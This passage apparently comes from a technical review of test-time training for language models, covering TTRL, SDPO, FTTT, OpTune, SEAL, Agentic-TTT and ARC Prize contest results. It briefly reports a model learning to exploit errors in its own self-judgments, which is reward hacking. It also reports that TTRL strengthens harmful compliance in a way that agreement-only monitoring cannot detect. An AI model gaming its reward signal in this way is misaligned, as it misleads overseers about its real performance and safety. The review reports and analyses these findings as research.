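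The model can also compare its candidate answers instead of counting them. Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, group the attempts by final answer, summarise one attempt from each group and ask the model to choose the most plausible. With an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, this raised the AIME 2024 score from 29.1% to 55.8%, 9.1 points above TTRL's score. This method can select a correct answer that only a few attempts reached, provided the model recognises good reasoning more reliably than it produces it.

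He and colleagues found some support for that condition in Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with a little arithmetic. A model trained on its own judgments of its solutions at first learned to exploit errors in those judgments, then recovered and kept improving. Judging a proposed solution to an open research question may be nearly as hard as finding it.

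### Familiarity with the task

Small models gained 40 points or more on MATH-500 after training on questions without being given the answers. They are unlikely to have learned that much mathematics, and the detailed results suggest a simpler explanation.

Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. A lack of mathematical ability would not make it do worse on easier problems. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072, and many were probably cut off. After TTRL, they averaged 624 tokens and the model solved 71.2% of these problems. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to state an answer and stop.

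Training on other questions also helped almost as much as training on the test questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that TTRL on the 30 AIME questions alone raised the same model's score on MATH-500 from 32.7% to 65.5%. Training on MATH-500 itself gave 73.0%, so about four-fifths of the gain did not depend on seeing the test questions. This fits He and colleagues' finding that training on wrong majority answers still improved scores on other benchmarks.

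Research from March 2026 supports this explanation. It compares base models, which have had only general training, with versions tuned for particular tasks, and finds that much of the gap between them disappears after test-time alignment. If brief adaptation can replace much of the tuning, then probably much of what the tuning taught was the form of the task, and the base model could already do much of the reasoning.

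Familiarity is a less convincing explanation for gains in models that have already been trained extensively in reasoning. TTRL still raised the AIME 2024 score of one such model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, from 51.7% to 69.2%, though the model had presumably already learned how to present an answer. Sharpening could explain this gain too, since a model that reaches the right answer in half of its attempts can improve a lot by becoming consistent. Neither explanation requires the model to find a kind of solution it had never produced before.

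### Harmful behaviour

Majority voting rewards agreement on any kind of question, so it can also strengthen habits unrelated to mathematics. When researchers added harmful prompts to TTRL's training data, the training amplified each model's existing tendency to respond safely or harmfully.

This is what we would expect from the two-answer example, with refusal and compliance as the two answers. If a model refuses 60% of the time, the vote usually favours refusal, but at 40% it usually favours compliance. Agreement among the model's attempts rises in either case, so an operator who monitors only agreement cannot tell whether the model is becoming safer or more dangerous. The risk is greatest for a system that keeps learning from its users' questions, because those users choose part of its training data.

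## Experiments that use more than a reward

Majority votes and checkers both reduce an attempt to a single number. When a program fails its tests, that number may be 0, but the software that runs the tests usually also prints an error message, such as "division by zero", along with the line where the program stopped and the input that stopped it. Standard reinforcement learning discards this message, so on a pass/fail problem it learns nothing until an attempt succeeds, even though every failure has produced information about what to change.

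### From an error message to a weight update

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, turn such messages into a training signal. Their method, *self-distillation policy optimisation* (SDPO), relies on in-context learning. A model that has just written a faulty program can often find the fault once it has the error message in its prompt. One round of SDPO has four steps:

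1. The model samples several attempts, and the checker returns feedback on each.
2. The system builds a second prompt from the question and the feedback. If another attempt in the same group succeeded, the prompt includes that attempt too.
3. The model reads its original attempt again under this second prompt and computes the probability of every possible next token at each position. It does not write a new answer.
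4. Training moves the probabilities that the model gives without the feedback towards those it gives with the feedback.

The researchers call the model with the feedback in its prompt the *self-teacher* and the same model without it the *student*. If x is the question, f the feedback and y_<t the part of the attempt before position t, the loss is

L = Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) ).

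The gradient passes only through the student's half of the formula. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback. The resulting update is a policy gradient in which each possible token has its own advantage,

A = log [ π(token | x, f, y_<t) / π(token | x, y_<t) ].

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose that after `n`, the student gives a probability of 0.9 to `+ 1` and 0.1 to a closing bracket, while the self-teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The advantage of `+ 1` is then log(0.2/0.9) ≈ −1.5, and the advantage of the bracket is log(0.8/0.1) ≈ +2.1. The feedback hardly changes the probabilities of earlier tokens, such as the function's name, so their advantages are close to 0.

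GRPO would give every token of this attempt the same advantage. SDPO assigns credit to individual tokens directly instead of averaging over many successes. It can also raise the probability of a token that appeared in none of the attempts, as it does with the bracket.

The method needs only modestly more computation than GRPO, because the model can process an existing text much faster than it can write one. Training can become unstable because the self-teacher changes whenever the student does, so Hübotter and colleagues let the self-teacher's weights follow the student's slowly. A training run on programming problems reached 49.3% with this precaution and 36.1% without it. Keeping the self-teacher fixed gave 48.8%, so most of the benefit comes from stability.

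### Which feedback helps

That run used the 131 most recent problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest questions. The model, Qwen3-8B, trained on feedback from half of each problem's tests, and the researchers scored it on all of the tests. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages into one number per attempt to separate the effect of the feedback's content from that of the token-by-token advantages. This version beat GRPO but did worse than the full method. They also varied what the self-teacher could read. The table shows how often the self-teacher solved the problems before training and the student's accuracy after 60 training steps.

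| In the self-teacher's prompt | Self-teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Test output, such as error messages | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt by the same model | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Showing the self-teacher the failed attempt made the results worse, apparently because the self-teacher then tended to repeat it. In every row the student ended up better than the original self-teacher, so the self-teacher's initial accuracy does not limit how accurate the student can become.

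Only the first row applies to a problem the model has never solved, because there is no successful attempt to learn from. With test output alone, SDPO reached about the same accuracy as GRPO, so much of SDPO's advantage in ordinary training depends on having successful attempts. However, GRPO needs them too, so error messages could still help on problems that have none.

### One hard problem at a time

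In the test-time experiment, each run trains Qwen3-8B on a single LiveCodeBench problem. A solution either passes or fails, so the model cannot improve its score gradually as it does in TTT-Discover. Hübotter and colleagues classed a problem as hard if fewer than half of the batches of 64 attempts by the frozen model contain a success, and as very hard if fewer than 3% do. They kept only the problems that at least one of the compared methods solved, which left 19 hard problems, nine of them very hard.

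Their measure, *discovery@k*, is the probability that a method finds a solution within k attempts. For a frozen model that samples every attempt independently, this equals pass@k. Unlike pass@k, it also applies to methods in which later attempts depend on earlier ones.

SDPO updated the weights after every 16 attempts. The two baselines used the frozen model, one with repeated sampling and the other with a multi-turn conversation that kept feedback from earlier attempts in the prompt. After roughly 800 to 1,000 attempts, the prompt reached 32,000 tokens and the system began dropping the oldest feedback. In the table's last two columns, a run that never succeeded counts as 2,750 attempts.

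| Method | Very hard, solved within 2,750 attempts | All 19, solved within 2,750 attempts | Very hard, mean attempts | All 19, mean attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 41.5% | 72.3% | 2,180 | 1,145 |
| Multi-turn conversation | 35.6% | 68.4% | 2,121 | 1,141 |
| SDPO | 53.2% | 78% | 1,739 | 894 |

According to the paper's abstract, SDPO needs a third as many attempts as the baselines. That figure comes from one point on the curve for very hard problems, where each method has a 22% chance of having found a solution. The mean number of attempts fell by only about a fifth. The true saving is probably larger, because runs were stopped at 2,750 attempts and the baselines failed more often.

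The figures for very hard problems rest on few successes. The repeated-sampling results are estimates from 2,944 attempts per problem, and the reported numbers match exactly one success on each of four of the nine problems and none on the other five. A single success has a 2,750/2,944 = 93% chance of falling within the first 2,750 attempts, and 93% of four-ninths is 41.5%. One success on a fifth problem would have raised the result by about ten points. SDPO's 53.2% corresponds to about 24 successes in 45 runs, and the conversation's 35.6% to 16.

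The choice of problems could also bias the comparison. If the researchers used the same 2,944 attempts both to identify very hard problems and to score repeated sampling, they may have picked problems on which the frozen model had been unlucky. Conversely, a problem could enter the set because of a single lucky attempt, which would inflate the score of whichever method made it.

Results varied widely between problems. Repeated sampling needed fewer attempts than SDPO on eight of the 19 problems, and the conversation also needed fewer on eight, though not the same eight. SDPO's strongest results were on two problems that took it 24 and 28 attempts on average, compared with 327 and 368 for repeated sampling. The conversation needed 70 and 61 on those problems, so much of the saving came from using the feedback, and a smaller part from training on it.

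SDPO was the only method to solve one of the very hard problems. It first succeeded after 321 attempts and 20 updates, while the frozen model failed every attempt. But SDPO needed 1,987 attempts on average, so its other runs on this problem must have taken much longer or failed.

### A teacher that cannot solve the problem

Before training, the self-teacher's accuracy was 0% on 15 of the 19 problems, including all nine very hard ones, and at most about 6% on the other four. Reading one error message was therefore almost never enough for the model to write a correct program, yet training it towards the self-teacher's predictions still led to solutions.

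This is possible because the self-teacher only has to give better probabilities for some of the tokens in an existing attempt, not produce a whole solution. If an error message leads it to assign a lower probability to an unsafe division, the student's next attempts may get past that line and fail somewhere else, which produces a new message. The student can then correct several faults one after another, although the self-teacher could not have corrected them all at once.

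The experiment supports this explanation but does not rule out others. Hübotter and colleagues did not test scrambled or empty feedback, so part of the gain could come from training that merely pushes the model away from its usual answers. They also did not run GRPO on these problems, so their claim that it would do no better than repeated sampling is based only on theory.

SDPO also needs a model that can use feedback. In ordinary training, its lead over GRPO grew with the size of the Qwen3 model, but it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Combining the two methods' advantage estimates, with a weight of 0.9 on GRPO's, helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the larger ones. Presumably, reading an error message changes a weak model's predictions in unhelpful ways, and the plain reward helps correct them.

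Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if the feedback is uninformative or misleading, and other research suggests that this limitation is serious. Chen and colleagues describe an influential finding that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make answers worse. They also report a study of literary translation in which repeated revision improved fluency and style more than accuracy. A self-teacher that learns only that an answer is wrong may likewise change the wording more than the substance.

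When a checker returns only a score, SDPO can use a successful attempt as feedback on the failed ones. This averaged 70.2% on science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, although GRPO did better in biology. This variant cannot help with a problem the model has never solved.

### Training on failed attempts

*Learning to Reason from Feedback at Test-Time* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2025) introduces FTTT (feedback-based test-time training), a method for learning from failures when the only feedback is whether an answer is right. The model attempts a question up to 32 times. After each failure, one gradient step on a LoRA adapter makes the sentence "Your answer is incorrect." more likely to follow the question and the attempt. In a second version, the original model also writes a summary of the attempt's mistakes, and the adapter trains on that too.

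The idea is that a model able to judge solutions to a question should also be able to solve it. However, a run ends with the first success, so every attempt in the training data is labelled "incorrect". The model can lower its loss by predicting "incorrect" after any answer, without learning to tell good answers from bad ones. The written summaries contain more specific information, but the model that writes them has just failed the question and has no evidence about where the mistake was.

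Li and colleagues tested FTTT on two sets of mathematics problems and two of programming problems, using only problems that the model got wrong with its single most likely answer. The table shows the percentage solved within 32 attempts, averaged over the four sets.

| Method | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Mistral, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine (repeated self-criticism and revision) | 44.5 | 26.2 |
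| Best-of-N | 66.7 | 59.9 |
| FTTT, verdict only | 67.4 | 61.3 |
| FTTT with written summaries | 68.2 | 60.4 |

FTTT scores much higher than Self-Refine but at most 1.5 points higher than best-of-N. Results for a single set varied by up to 3 points between runs, so its lead over best-of-N may not be real. The summaries helped one model and hurt the other, which Li and colleagues attribute to differences in how well the models criticise their own work.

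The reported running times for 32 attempts per question on one of the mathematics sets were about three GPU-hours for best-of-N, three for the verdict-only version of FTTT, four for the version with summaries and 20 for Self-Refine. In four hours, best-of-N could have made about 42 attempts per question, which might have closed the gap. The mathematics experiments also used the answer key to check each attempt, so the method would need another checker for questions with no known answer.

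### A learned update rule

FTTT takes an ordinary gradient step on a substitute loss, which may point in the wrong direction for the real one. Li and colleagues' second method, OpTune, trains a small network to correct the direction. The network receives the gradient from a failed attempt and outputs a different change to the weights. It learns beforehand from questions with known answers, and its own loss is

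−log π_new(correct answer | question),

where π_new is the language model after the change. The network therefore learns to propose changes that make correct answers more likely.

A full gradient would be too large an input for OpTune. The gradient of a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries. But the gradient from a single token is the product of two vectors, one from the input to the matrix and one from the error at its output. OpTune processes these two vectors, 8,192 numbers in all, and multiplies its two output vectors to get the new weight change. It adjusts only a few matrices in the last two layers of the language model and has 439,000 trainable weights.

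OpTune has seen correct answers in training, so a model fine-tuned on training questions in the usual way and then sampled 32 times is a fairer baseline than a frozen model. These results cover the three sets that come with training questions.

| Method, 32 attempts | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, best-of-N | 66.5 | 58.2 |
| Model fine-tuned with LoRA, best-of-N | 70.7 | 62.6 |
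| OpTune | 74.8 | 63.6 |

Fine-tuning alone accounts for about half of OpTune's gain with Llama and about four-fifths with Mistral. The remaining 4.1 points with Llama exceed any gain from FTTT, which suggests that a learned update can make better use of a failure than a standard gradient step can.

OpTune uses only the latest attempt, and its training covers only one update. Training on longer sequences of updates would involve sampling new attempts, and gradients cannot pass through that sampling. OpTune also did worse than most alternatives with a budget of two attempts, because the first attempt comes from the original model and usually fails.

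### Rewarding a model for its training data

Another form of preparation teaches the model to write its own training material. In SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues presented in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model turns a text into notes, such as a list of the text's implications, and then trains on them. In a preparatory stage, the model earns a reward when training on its notes improves its performance. The reward thus measures the effect of an update, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it measures the quality of an answer. Computing each reward takes a lot of compute, because it requires a training run followed by a test.

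*Agentic-TTT*, a paper from October 2026, compares SEAL with other methods, using a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. Its version of SEAL has the model write five sets of notes and trains an adapter on them, apparently without the preparatory stage. One test used questions about short passages that were no longer in the prompt. The frozen model answered 4.0% of these questions correctly, and SEAL raised this to 46.7%. But when the system applied SEAL to every kind of question, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 15.8% in mathematics and from 25.0% to 1.4% in programming.

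A passage contains facts that the model can memorise, but a mathematics question does not contain its solution, so notes on it can only restate the problem or add unverified claims. Training was also aggressive, with ten passes through the notes at ten times the learning rate the same paper used for the few-shot method of Akyürek and colleagues. Such large drops mean the updates damaged abilities the model already had. Fully trained SEAL might write better notes, so these numbers are not a fair test of the complete method.

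### Learning whether to update

*Agentic-TTT* starts from the observation that a method can be very useful for one kind of question and harmful for another. It trains a *controller*, a LoRA adapter on the same language model, to decide what to do with each incoming question. The controller has four possible actions:

- store the question, or material that comes with it, in a pool of similar ones
- train an adapter on a pool, using one of five methods
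- load an adapter from an earlier question
- answer, with or without an adapter

The five methods are TTRL, SEAL, the leave-one-out procedure of Akyürek and colleagues, TLM (which trains on the input text), and a search method that learns from tests or from agreement among its answers. The system can use TTRL once a pool contains 16 questions. The original model stays frozen, and each pool has its own adapter, so training on one kind of question cannot overwrite what the system has learned from another.

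The controller learned in two stages. An untrained model would rarely produce a valid sequence of actions, so reinforcement learning from scratch would have little to reward. In the first stage, the researchers therefore measured which methods helped on the training questions, gave the model hints about the right actions, and fine-tuned it on 2,072 of the resulting decisions with the hints removed. In the second stage, the model tried eight sequences of actions for each training input. The reward was the improvement over the frozen model's answer, minus penalties for computation and invalid actions.

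The evaluation used 176 new questions from eight fields. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in six of these fields and overall.

| Field | Frozen model | Always TTRL | Always SEAL | Always TLM | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52.6 | 63.1 | 15.8 | 52.6 | 70.1 |
| Programming | 25.0 | 20.8 | 1.4 | 25.0 | 41.7 |
| Grid puzzles | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 38.1 |
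| Logic games | 36.7 | 60.0 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 73.4 |
| Short passages, text hidden | 4.0 | 8.0 | 46.7 | 4.0 | 38.7 |
| Books, text hidden | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 86.7 | 23.3 |
| All eight fields | 25.6 | 33.5 | 24.8 | 26.0 | 51.0 |

Choosing a method by the question's similarity to training examples gave 34.7% overall. The first stage of training alone gave 37.5%, and reinforcement learning added another 13.5 points. Over three runs, the system corrected 141 of the frozen model's wrong answers and made seven right answers wrong. It reused adapters it had already built on 100 questions, which helped on 61 and hurt on one.

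Always using TLM did far better than the controller on the book questions. (This column of the paper's table is inconsistent, since the gain on books alone should raise the overall score to about 30%.) There were only ten book questions, but they show that the controller does not reliably find the best method even when that method is available.

The choice of questions makes these results look better than they would in ordinary use. The researchers selected about 65% of the collection because some form of updating had already helped on those questions. When they applied the search method to all 500 problems in MATH-500, only 35 met their criterion for a large gain. Hiding the passages and books also favours methods that store text in weights, since in practice a user could often put the relevant text back into the prompt.

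The approach raised the overall scores of three other models by 13.6 to 18.9 points, but it didn't help in every field. A Llama model got worse at mathematics and programming, and a larger Qwen model got worse at logic games and medical questions. During training, the controller learns from questions with known answers. In use, it usually can't check whether an update helped, so it depends on new questions resembling those it trained on.

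### The changed role of the reward, and its cost

Most of these systems still use reinforcement learning. SDPO keeps the policy gradient but replaces the advantages with more detailed ones. SEAL and Agentic-TTT use rewards to learn how to choose or prepare an update. This training happens beforehand, on many questions with known answers, so the controller or model can learn from an average over many successes. At test time, the new information comes from error messages, documents or solved examples. This avoids the main weakness of naive test-time reinforcement learning, whose only source of information is the scores on one problem. But the training only prepares the system for test problems that resemble the training questions.

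None of the main comparisons gives both sides the same amount of computation.

| Method | Main baseline | Held equal | Not held equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO at test time | Repeated sampling and conversation | Number of attempts | Cost of weight updates, length of prompts |
| FTTT | Best-of-N | Number of attempts | Up to a third more GPU time for FTTT |
| OpTune | Fine-tuned model with best-of-N | Number of attempts | Cost of training beforehand |
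| Agentic-TTT | One answer from a frozen model | Underlying model | Nearly all computation |

The effect of SDPO depends on the baseline. Repeated sampling requires no weight updates, so a user with enough hardware can run all 2,750 attempts at once. SDPO has to stop to update the weights after every 16 attempts, so the same number of attempts takes about 170 sequential rounds. A conversation is also sequential, and its prompts of up to 32,000 tokens make each attempt use more compute.

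The mismatch in computation is largest for Agentic-TTT, whose updates used about 1,376 times as much as one direct answer when there was no penalty for computation. The strongest penalty tested reduced this to 887 times and raised the share of questions answered without an update from 12% to 40%. Milder penalties reduced computation by about 30% and slightly improved the average score, so some updates had been unnecessary. A frozen model that used the same computation for sampling and voting would be a more demanding baseline than a single answer.

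## Contest results and the performance of frozen models

Public contests have controls that most of these comparisons lack. The organisers give every entry the same hardware, run it on problems its developers have never seen, and compute the score themselves. But the entries differ in their models, training data and search methods as well as whether they update weights, and teams do not have to submit a version without the updates. A contest can therefore show that a whole system works on new problems, but not how much each part contributed.

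The most relevant contests are those of ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that maintains the ARC puzzles. They take place on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions.

### ARC Prize from 2024 to 2026

At the start of 2024, four years after the first contest, the best score on the original puzzles (now called ARC-AGI-1) was 33%. That year's winning team, the ARChitects, reached 53.5% on the hidden puzzles with a system that used test-time training.

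In 2025 the contest moved to ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format. At least two people without special training had solved each puzzle. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), each entry ran on four Nvidia L4 graphics cards without internet access and was tested on 240 new puzzles. Half of these determined the leaderboard during the contest, and the other half determined the final ranking. A score of 85% would have won the $700,000 grand prize.

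No team came close to the target score. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams took part and that the top four scored 24.03%, 16.53%, 12.64% and 6.67%. The winning team, NVARC, started from the ARChitects' 2024 system and added a large amount of synthetic training data. According to NVIDIA, whose researchers formed the team, NVARC's model had only 4 billion weights. The ARChitects came second with a new model that fills in a grid and then repeatedly revises it. MindsAI, in third place, combined test-time training with voting over transformed versions of each puzzle and new pretraining techniques.

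Chollet and colleagues credit test-time training with the top scores in both years, while ARC Prize (2025) credits test-time adaptation together with data augmentation. The contest results don't show how much each method contributed. NVARC might have won because of its synthetic puzzles, with test-time training helping it no more than it helped other entries. Some of the 7.5-point gap between first and second place may also be due to the choice of puzzles, since a score near 24% on 120 puzzles has a standard error of about 4 points.

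The rules also influence which methods do well. An offline entry on four modest graphics cards cannot use a large commercial model, so teams must get as much as they can from a small one. Test-time training suits these conditions, so its success among the winners does not show that it would beat a much larger frozen model.

In 2026, ARC Prize is running the ARC-AGI-2 contest for the last time. It has kept the 85% target but promises the grand prize to the top score (*ARC-AGI-2 Competition*). Submissions are due on 2 November, and ARC Prize plans to announce the results on 4 December, so there is no final ranking yet.

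One entry combined NVARC's 2025 system with AlexNot, a program that Case and Danger built and describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. AlexNot has no weights to train and searches for short rules that explain the solved pairs. It finishes all 240 puzzles in under five minutes on the contest hardware, which leaves nearly all the available time for NVARC. The combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC's own score of 24.03% came from a different set of puzzles, so the 7.5-point difference is only a rough measure of what AlexNot adds.

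A second contest in 2026 uses ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small video games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Because there are no solved pairs, an agent can't use the leave-one-out exercises of Akyürek and colleagues and has to produce its own training data by playing.

ARC Prize awarded interim prizes in June to three entries, all of which ran open models with 27 or 31 billion weights. The winner, from Tufa Labs, writes and runs Python code to examine the game, and deletes its oldest messages when the prompt fills up. The other two take images of the board as input and keep written reflections on what they have learned. ARC Prize mentions no weight updates in its descriptions of the entries, but they may have used them. Tufa Labs attributes its gains to better base models and the use of images, and found that hand-made tools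 worsened its results.

### Small networks that train on the test puzzles

Some systems do almost all of their learning at test time. CompressARC, which won third prize for papers in the 2025 contest, starts each puzzle with a randomly initialised network of 76,000 weights. It has no pretraining and does not learn from other puzzles. It uses gradient descent to search for weights that give the shortest possible description of the puzzle, on the principle that a short description must capture the rule. The system solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle took about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

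A network can therefore solve a fifth of the older puzzles from a few solved pairs each, if its design already reflects some of the puzzles' symmetries.

The Singapore company Sapient released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million weights, in June 2025. Its developers reported that it scored 41% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and credited a brain-inspired design with two modules, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* checks both the score and the explanation. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, which is two or three puzzles out of 120.

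HRM's two modules mattered little. An ordinary transformer of the same size, without any tuning, came within about 5 points of HRM. The outer loop, which feeds the predicted grid back into the model for revision, mattered far more. Allowing one revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from using the loop in training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained without revisions, even when both answered in a single pass.

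ARC Prize then tried to isolate how much training on the test puzzles contributed. HRM normally trains on solved pairs from 960 puzzles, including the 400 evaluation puzzles, but it never sees the answers it is scored on. When ARC Prize removed the other 560 puzzles, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concluded that HRM is essentially a test-time training method without pretraining.

This experiment measures what the other puzzles contribute, but it does not compare HRM with a frozen version of itself. A frozen version could not work on a new puzzle, because HRM's input contains only the new grid and a code identifying the puzzle, not the solved pairs. HRM has to learn during training which rule belongs to which code. A language model can instead infer the rule from solved pairs in its prompt, and the experiment does not show which approach works better.

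Training on all 400 evaluation puzzles together may also have raised HRM's score. ARC Prize did not have time to train a separate HRM on each puzzle, but it speculates that the result would be close to the 21% it reports for CompressARC. If so, about half of the 41% comes from each puzzle's own solved pairs, a quarter from the other evaluation puzzles and a quarter from the remaining 560. Only the first half would be available for a new puzzle that arrives alone.

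Later systems improved on HRM's score with similar or smaller networks. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million weights, reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found that much of the model's ARC-AGI-1 score depends on transforming each puzzle many times and taking a majority vote. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on the public training and evaluation puzzles, again with the answers hidden. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The 400 ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles cost 67 cents in total, or less than a fifth of a cent each.

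The best result of this kind comes from Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). A transformer with 75 million weights, trained from scratch on ARC data, solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles after a little over four hours on one graphics card. It solved about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, and a group of eight such models solved 22%. Cognizant credits several features, including a representation that preserves the grid's two dimensions and a step that reranks candidate answers. Cognizant measured these scores itself on public puzzles, and scores may be lower on hidden puzzles, as HRM's was by 9 points when ARC Prize tested it.

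### General-purpose models on the same puzzles

Large commercial models have overtaken all of these systems. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2. A *harness* written by the company Poetiq raised this to 54%. A harness is software that controls how a model works on a task, and Poetiq's has the model refine its solutions in repeated rounds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 95.0% for the company's new model in the results table for its September 2026 launch. This is OpenAI's own figure, and it cannot refer to the puzzles used for the contest's final ranking, because ARC Prize does not expose those to commercial models.

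The leading models all scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark appeared in March 2026, according to The Decoder. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. With a second harness, which also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, Astra scored 99.9%. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

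The best scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is just as clear at the same setting. The scores were 62.7% and 98.6% at the maximum setting, and 54.8% and 99.9% two settings lower. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows a similar effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 7.8% in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after each action, and 38.3% in OpenAI's own run, which kept the reasoning and condensed old context.

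François Chollet, who created ARC, considers such settings fair if they are available to every user and were not developed for the benchmark. He objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. Such knowledge can be worthless elsewhere. The Decoder describes a hand-built harness that scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

The natural assumption is that Astra's weights stay frozen while it plays, since a provider normally serves many users from one set of weights, but the published scores do not prove this. ARC Prize describes what its two harnesses carry from one step to the next, which does not establish whether the weights change on OpenAI's servers. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* states that nothing about the model changed between the two runs, but this is a newspaper's summary, not a technical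 disclosure by OpenAI.

High scores may also overstate how well these models handle unfamiliar problems. When Chollet and colleagues tested a Gemini 3 model, its reasoning referred to the colours that ARC assigns to the digits 0 to 9, even though the prompt contained only numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They conclude that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training, and that this may help it even with hidden puzzles if these are similar enough to the public ones. They could not measure the size of the effect or tell whether it was intentional. The same doubt applies to NVARC, which deliberately used synthetic puzzles to make the hidden ones more familiar to its model.

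ARC Prize also cautions that closed games with fixed rules lack the open-ended complexity of the real world, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A near-perfect score shows that a model can learn such games efficiently, but an open research problem may have no rules that the model could discover in a few hundred moves.

### Cost and model size

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, because score alone is a poor basis for comparing a 4-billion-parameter model with a large commercial one. The table lists both figures for systems with a known cost on ARC-AGI-2.

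| System | Size | Trains on the test puzzles | Cost per puzzle | Score | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | No neural network | No | $0.000035 | 13.33% | Its developers, on public puzzles |
| HRM | 27 million weights | Yes | $1.68 | 2% | ARC Prize |
| NVARC | 4 billion weights | Yes | $0.20 | 24.03% | ARC Prize |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not given | Unknown | $0.81 | 31% | ARC Prize |
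| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | Not given | Unknown | $31 | 54% | ARC Prize |

NVARC spent about $0.83 per solved puzzle, compared with $2.61 for Gemini 3 Pro and $57 for Gemini 3 Pro with the harness. NVARC, a small model with test-time training, was thus the cheapest of the three per solved puzzle in late 2025, although it solved the fewest. These figures cover only the test. NVARC's excludes the cost of generating synthetic puzzles and fine-tuning on them, while the price of a commercial model presumably helps pay for its original training.

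A higher reasoning setting can lower the total cost. With the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, Astra's total cost fell from about $48,000 at the medium reasoning setting to $26,000 at the maximum, because it needed fewer actions to finish each game.

The contests therefore show only that test-time training has helped small models under tight hardware limits, with gains that held up on hidden puzzles. High scores may not require it, because general-purpose models with no disclosed weight updates score far higher. It might still help those larger models, but nobody has published a comparison of Astra with and without it. The theory and experiments on model size suggest that the benefit would be smaller for them, at least on familiar material.

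### The case for frozen weights

The strongest argument for frozen weights is that a model can keep what it learns in text instead. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a post from early 2026, sets out this case before questioning it. The context window, the text a model can take in at once, holds hundreds of pages, and in some models more than a million tokens. A system can also store documents outside the model and retrieve the relevant parts, load instruction files at the start of each session, and summarise its work when the window fills up. Developers have begun training models to manage this process themselves. In one method, the model opens a separate branch for each subtask and keeps only a short summary afterwards, which reduces the active context about tenfold. The post compares these tools to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings.

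Search can also use the same information as test-time training. The solved pairs in an ARC puzzle can serve as training data or as a test of candidate rules. Two papers that won prizes in 2025 describe systems that generate many candidate rules, one in ordinary language and the other in Python. Each system checks its candidates against the pairs, improves the best ones and repeats the process. The weights need not change, because the pairs show which candidates are wrong.

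Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are the best evidence for this side. ARC Prize observed that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. The difference between its results under the two harnesses also shows how much a model's performance depends on what it is allowed to remember. This comparison holds the model constant, which the Kaggle rankings cannot do.

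Frozen weights have practical advantages too. A provider can process many users' requests together in a batch, but giving each user separate weights would break up these batches. Updating the weights can also change a model's behaviour after its developers have finished testing it for safety.

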